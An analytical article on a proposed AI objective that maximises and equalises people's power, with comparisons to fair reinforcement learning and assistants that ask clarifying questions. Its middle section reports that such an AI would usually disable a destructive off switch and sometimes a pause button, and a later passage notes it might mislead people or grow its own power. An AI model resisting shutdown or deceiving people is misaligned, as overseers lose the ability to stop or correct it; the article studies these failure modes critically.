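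### From one person to everybody

Three more layers combine the power of different people, at different times and in different possible futures:

| Layer | Formula | Effect of a higher parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | I = log₂ Σ C^ζ | ζ favours goals that people can reach reliably |
| People | P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI) | ξ protects those with the least power |
| Time | T = −log₂ Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηP) | η evens out power over time |
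| Chance | L = −log₂ E[2^(−ρT)] | ρ makes the AI avoid uncertain futures |

Here γ is a number below 1 that gives later moments less weight, and E is the average over possible futures. The 2025 version corresponds to ρ = 1, the only value at which the AI can calculate the score by working backwards one step at a time.

The formula for people is the Kolm–Pollak formula in bits, except that it doesn't divide by the number of people. Since each extra bit doubles a person's options, the formula also belongs to the power family when applied to X, with an inequality aversion of 1 + ξ. At ξ = 1, the value the 2025 paper recommends, raising P means lowering the sum of 1/X over everybody. If two people have two options each, the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If one of them is left with a single possible outcome, the sum is more than 1 however many options the other person gets. The AI would therefore never reduce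 one person to a single possible outcome to give more options to one other person who already has at least two.

Two other people are enough to remove that protection. With three people at two options each, the sum is 1.5. Leaving one of them no choice and giving the other two five options each lowers the sum to 1.4, so the AI would prefer that. A corollary in the 2026 paper shows that the protection holds against k others, each starting with two options, if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. For the protection to hold against everybody else in a world of eight billion people, ξ would have to be about 33.

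The axioms determine the shape of the formula but not the value of ξ. One axiom is separability, and another requires that the ranking stay the same if all goals become harder to reach by the same factor. Such a change lowers everyone's power by the same number of bits, and only linear and exponential functions preserve the ranking under every such shift. The transfer principle then leaves only the exponential function that favours the less powerful. For time and chance, the axioms also allow a neutral formula and one that rewards spread. Heitzig and Potham choose the versions that penalise it because they want the AI to reduce unevenness and uncertainty.

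### What the AI would do

The 2025 paper includes one experiment with a trained agent. A robot shares a small grid with one human, who wants to reach a square behind a locked door. The robot isn't given this goal and treats every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the human's way. The result is encouraging for the power measure, but the experiment didn't test inequality aversion, because with one human the sum over people has a single term.

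The evidence for other behaviours comes from mathematical analysis of very small examples and from informal reasoning. One example concerns commands that people give by mistake. Suppose a person errs 10% of the time and each step of delay makes reaching a goal worth 1% less. If the AI acts on the first command, the person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.89. Asking for confirmation once, and starting again if the answers differ, raises it to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it slightly, so the AI asks once. (The 2025 paper had put the number at two.)

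The AI would also tend to announce in advance how it will respond to commands. This is because people in the 2025 model prepare for the worst action the AI has not ruled out, so each commitment lets them plan better.

Less reassuringly, the AI would usually disable an off switch that destroys it, because people would lose its help for good. A pause button adds 1 bit to a person's power, but people lose the AI's help while it is paused. In a numerical example in the 2026 paper, the AI disables the pause button if it expects to spend more than about one eleventh of its time paused. However, the proof appears to misapply the formula. It scores y bits of power as −y^(−ξη), but the definition gives −2^(−ξηy). Under the formula as defined, the AI tolerates less pausing the more its help is worth. With both parameters at 1, it would always leave the button on if its help were worth only 1 bit. With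 help worth 10 bits, as in the example, it would disable the button if it expected to spend more than about a thousandth of its time paused.

### Equal chances or equal outcomes

Designers who dislike inequality and face uncertainty can average over chance before or after applying the welfare function. Suppose an AI minimises the sum of 1/X, where X is each person's number of options. It can give two people two options each, which scores 1, or toss a fair coin that gives the winner 16 options and the loser 1. Averaging first gives each person 8.5 options, so the toss counts as perfectly equal and scores 0.24, far better than 1. Averaging last gives the toss a score of 1 + 1/16 = 1.06, slightly worse than 1.

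Heitzig and Potham average over futures in the last layer, so they mostly take the second approach. But their measure of a person's power already accounts for chance, because C is a probability. Before the toss, each person is certain of one outcome and has a 50% chance of being able to choose any of the other 15. With ζ at 2, that counts as 1 + 15 × ¼ = 4.75 options each, and the sum is only 0.42. The toss therefore scores well until the coin lands and badly afterwards. If ξ, η and ρ are all 1 and later moments count as much as earlier ones, the AI prefers two options each when the period after the toss is more than about nine times as long as the period before it.

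In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond argued that equal chances matter in themselves. In an example like his, a planner has one good that cannot be divided, and can either give it to Ann or toss a coin between Ann and Bob. Either way, one person gets the good and the other gets nothing. If the planner scores each outcome with any welfare function that treats the two people alike, then averages the scores, the two plans rank equally. Diamond preferred the coin because it gives Bob a fair chance. He was criticising John Harsanyi's case for adding up utilities, which assumes that if two results are equally good, a gamble between them is as good as either.

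Defenders of outcomes reply that people live with the result, not the average. If Ann wins the toss, Bob is no better off than if the planner had simply given her the good. The planner also seems to have the same reason to toss again once Ann has won, and so might never hand over the good. Diamond's supporters can answer that Bob has already had his chance, but a planner who accepts this has to consider past chances as well as present holdings. Averaging first also can't distinguish Broome's two gambles, which offer the same individual prospects although only one always ends in equality.

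An appendix to the 2026 paper describes an alternative that first combines each person's power across time and chance, then combines the results across people. If ξ is above 1, this version matches Diamond's preference. With ξ at 2 and the other two parameters at 1, the sum (lower is better) is 1.00 if Ann gets 16 options and Bob 1 for certain, and 0.56 if a coin toss decides who gets which. The two plans tie at ξ = 1. Heitzig and Potham keep the original order for practical reasons, including that a measure of everybody's present power can serve as a reward at each step of training.

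### Fair agents that average first

Researchers in fair reinforcement learning often average returns across runs before calculating welfare. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* that this order is necessary, and that maximising the average welfare of separate runs cannot guarantee fair treatment. They apply the generalised Gini function, a rank-weighted sum, to expected returns.

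If one policy earns (10, 0) for two users and another earns (0, 10), an agent that chooses between them at random gives each user 5 on average. Under a generalised Gini function that puts a weight of 2/3 on the worse-off user and 1/3 on the other, the random policy scores 5 and each fixed policy scores 3.3. This is why randomness can make a policy fairer, as Siddique and colleagues found in their earlier paper. They also proved that any policy that is fair under this function is best for some fixed set of weights on the users. That result depends on allowing randomness. If the agent could choose only (10, 0), (0, 10) or (4, 4), then (4, 4) would score highest under the generalised Gini function, but no fixed weights would make it the best choice.

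The new method makes a trained agent fairer without retraining it. A second network, the critic, estimates how much each action will add to welfare, and the method raises the probability of actions with high estimates. The critic's input has to include what each user has received so far. For example, the next unit should go to the second user if the totals are (10, 2), but to the first if they are (2, 10).

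However, the critic learns to maximise a different quantity from the one the paper argues for. Its reward at each step is the change in the welfare of the running totals, and over a run these changes add up to the welfare of the final totals. A theorem in the paper shows that this training maximises the expected welfare of realised returns, which Siddique and colleagues then treat as equivalent to their stated objective. The two can differ when results vary from run to run. For example, a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) scores 5 under the stated objective, higher than the 4 for a certain (4, 4), but only 3.3 under the critic's reward, where (4, 4) still scores 4.

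The experiments don't isolate the effect of this mismatch. In a simulation of sea otters and the abalone they eat, the adjusted agents kept the two populations closest to each other and had the highest minimum population, with a competitive total. In another simulation, agents harvest four crops that grow back at different rates:

| Agent | Total reward | Lowest crop | Highest crop |
|---|---|---|---|
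| PPO, a standard training method | 700 | 0.01 | 700 |
| PPO with the critic added | 804 | 0.03 | 724 |
| PPO trained directly on welfare | 483 | 52 | 203 |

The critic increased the total, but almost all of the gain outside the dominant crop went to the two middle crops. Direct training raised the lowest crop much more, but reduced the total by 31%. It had no such effect with the study's other two training methods, where the lowest crop stayed below 0.1.

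### An assistant that looks at outcomes

Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, explicitly choose to average last. They model an AI assistant that knows how tastes vary across the population but not what a particular user wants. A request leaves n yes-or-no details open, such as whether an email should begin with a greeting. Users belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes, and on each detail a user departs from the group's taste with probability p. The assistant asks about k details and guesses the rest, and the user's benefit is

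U = n − k − (number of wrong guesses)

The objective applies a function from the power family to each user's benefit, and then averages.

Suppose there are three details, p is zero, and 90% of users belong to one group. If the assistant assumes the majority's taste without asking, the majority get 3 and the minority get 0, for an average of 2.7. One question would reveal the user's group and give everybody 2. An assistant that maximises the plain average doesn't ask. Under Park and colleagues' objective, it asks if inequality aversion is above about 0.74. If the designer instead averaged over users before applying the function, the assistant would never ask, because the comparison would be 2.7 against 2 at every level of inequality aversion.

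Randomness doesn't help here. If the groups are the same size and the assistant asks nothing, guessing one group's taste gives half the users 3 and the other half 0. Tossing a coin to decide which taste to guess gives both groups an equal chance, but leads to the same split. Hedging is better: the assistant can match two details to one group's taste and the third to the other's, which gives the groups 2 and 1. Park and colleagues prove that for any set of answers, some fixed response does at least as well as a random one.

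With ten details and p at 0.1, the best number of questions first rises as inequality aversion increases, then falls back to zero. When tastes are noisy, there is always some chance that a user disagrees with every guess and gets no benefit, however many questions the assistant asked. This is more likely when the assistant makes fewer guesses, so an assistant concerned only with the worst case asks nothing.

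That reversal depends on a question reducing a user's benefit as much as a wrong guess does. Park and colleagues also used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, with each question reducing the benefit by 0.3 times as much as a wrong guess. The best number of questions was 4 for the plain average, 9 at an inequality aversion of 5, and 10 at an inequality aversion of 10. Asking about all ten leaves every user with a benefit of 7, so there is no reason to return to guessing.

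Averaging first suits gambles that people face many times. But repetition doesn't help a user with unusual tastes, because an assistant that guesses the majority's taste will be wrong about that user repeatedly. The designer therefore has to distinguish the chance of a bad result from the chance of being someone who always gets one.

### Whether power is the right quantity

People want company and relief from pain for their own sake, not only the ability to get them. A miserable person with many options scores well on this measure. Heitzig and Potham would answer that an AI can't reliably learn what people want, because people's goals change and their behaviour is consistent with many goals. In the 2026 paper they suggest a compromise, in which the AI starts with no view about people's goals and gradually gives more weight to those that people seem to have.

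The measure also depends on how finely someone divides up the goals. A person who can choose among 16 shades of paint has 4 bits of power, but one who can only accept or refuse an operation has 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham recognise this problem and suggest deriving the goals from the AI's model of the world, with every state as a possible goal. The measure then depends on how much detail the model includes.

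The score also falls whenever the population grows, however much power the new person has, because each additional person adds a positive term to the sum of 1/X. Dividing by the number of people would fix this but violate the axiom that adding an all-powerful person should not change the score. Both papers acknowledge that questions of population ethics are likely to arise, but don't resolve them.

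Estimating power is likely to be difficult outside a small grid. The AI needs a model of how the world works and of how people would behave for each goal they might have. An error in either could make people look more powerful than they are, and Heitzig and Potham warn that training might produce such errors. They call for independent teams to try to break the approach, and leave methods for large environments to a later paper. Even with an accurate model, the AI might mislead people about each other's intentions if false beliefs helped them cooperate. The AI's own power isn't counted in the sum, so it could also grow faster than anybody else's.

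Equalising power could also hold back specialists. Suppose m units of training give a person m² bits of power, so concentrating the training produces more total power. With 1 unit to divide between two people at ξ = 1, the AI gives all of it to one of them. With 4 units, it gives 2 to each, for a total of 8 bits, although giving all 4 to one person would produce 16. This matters less for a surgeon, because the sum includes any power her patients gain from her skill, than for a scientist whose discoveries are valuable but don't give other people more options.

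A designer could avoid some of this by using the measure as a limit instead of a goal. Heitzig and Potham describe a rule that lets the AI help its user through any action that isn't expected to reduce aggregate power in the long run. If neither person in the example has any training at the start, the rule would allow all 4 units to go to one of them, because the other would lose nothing.
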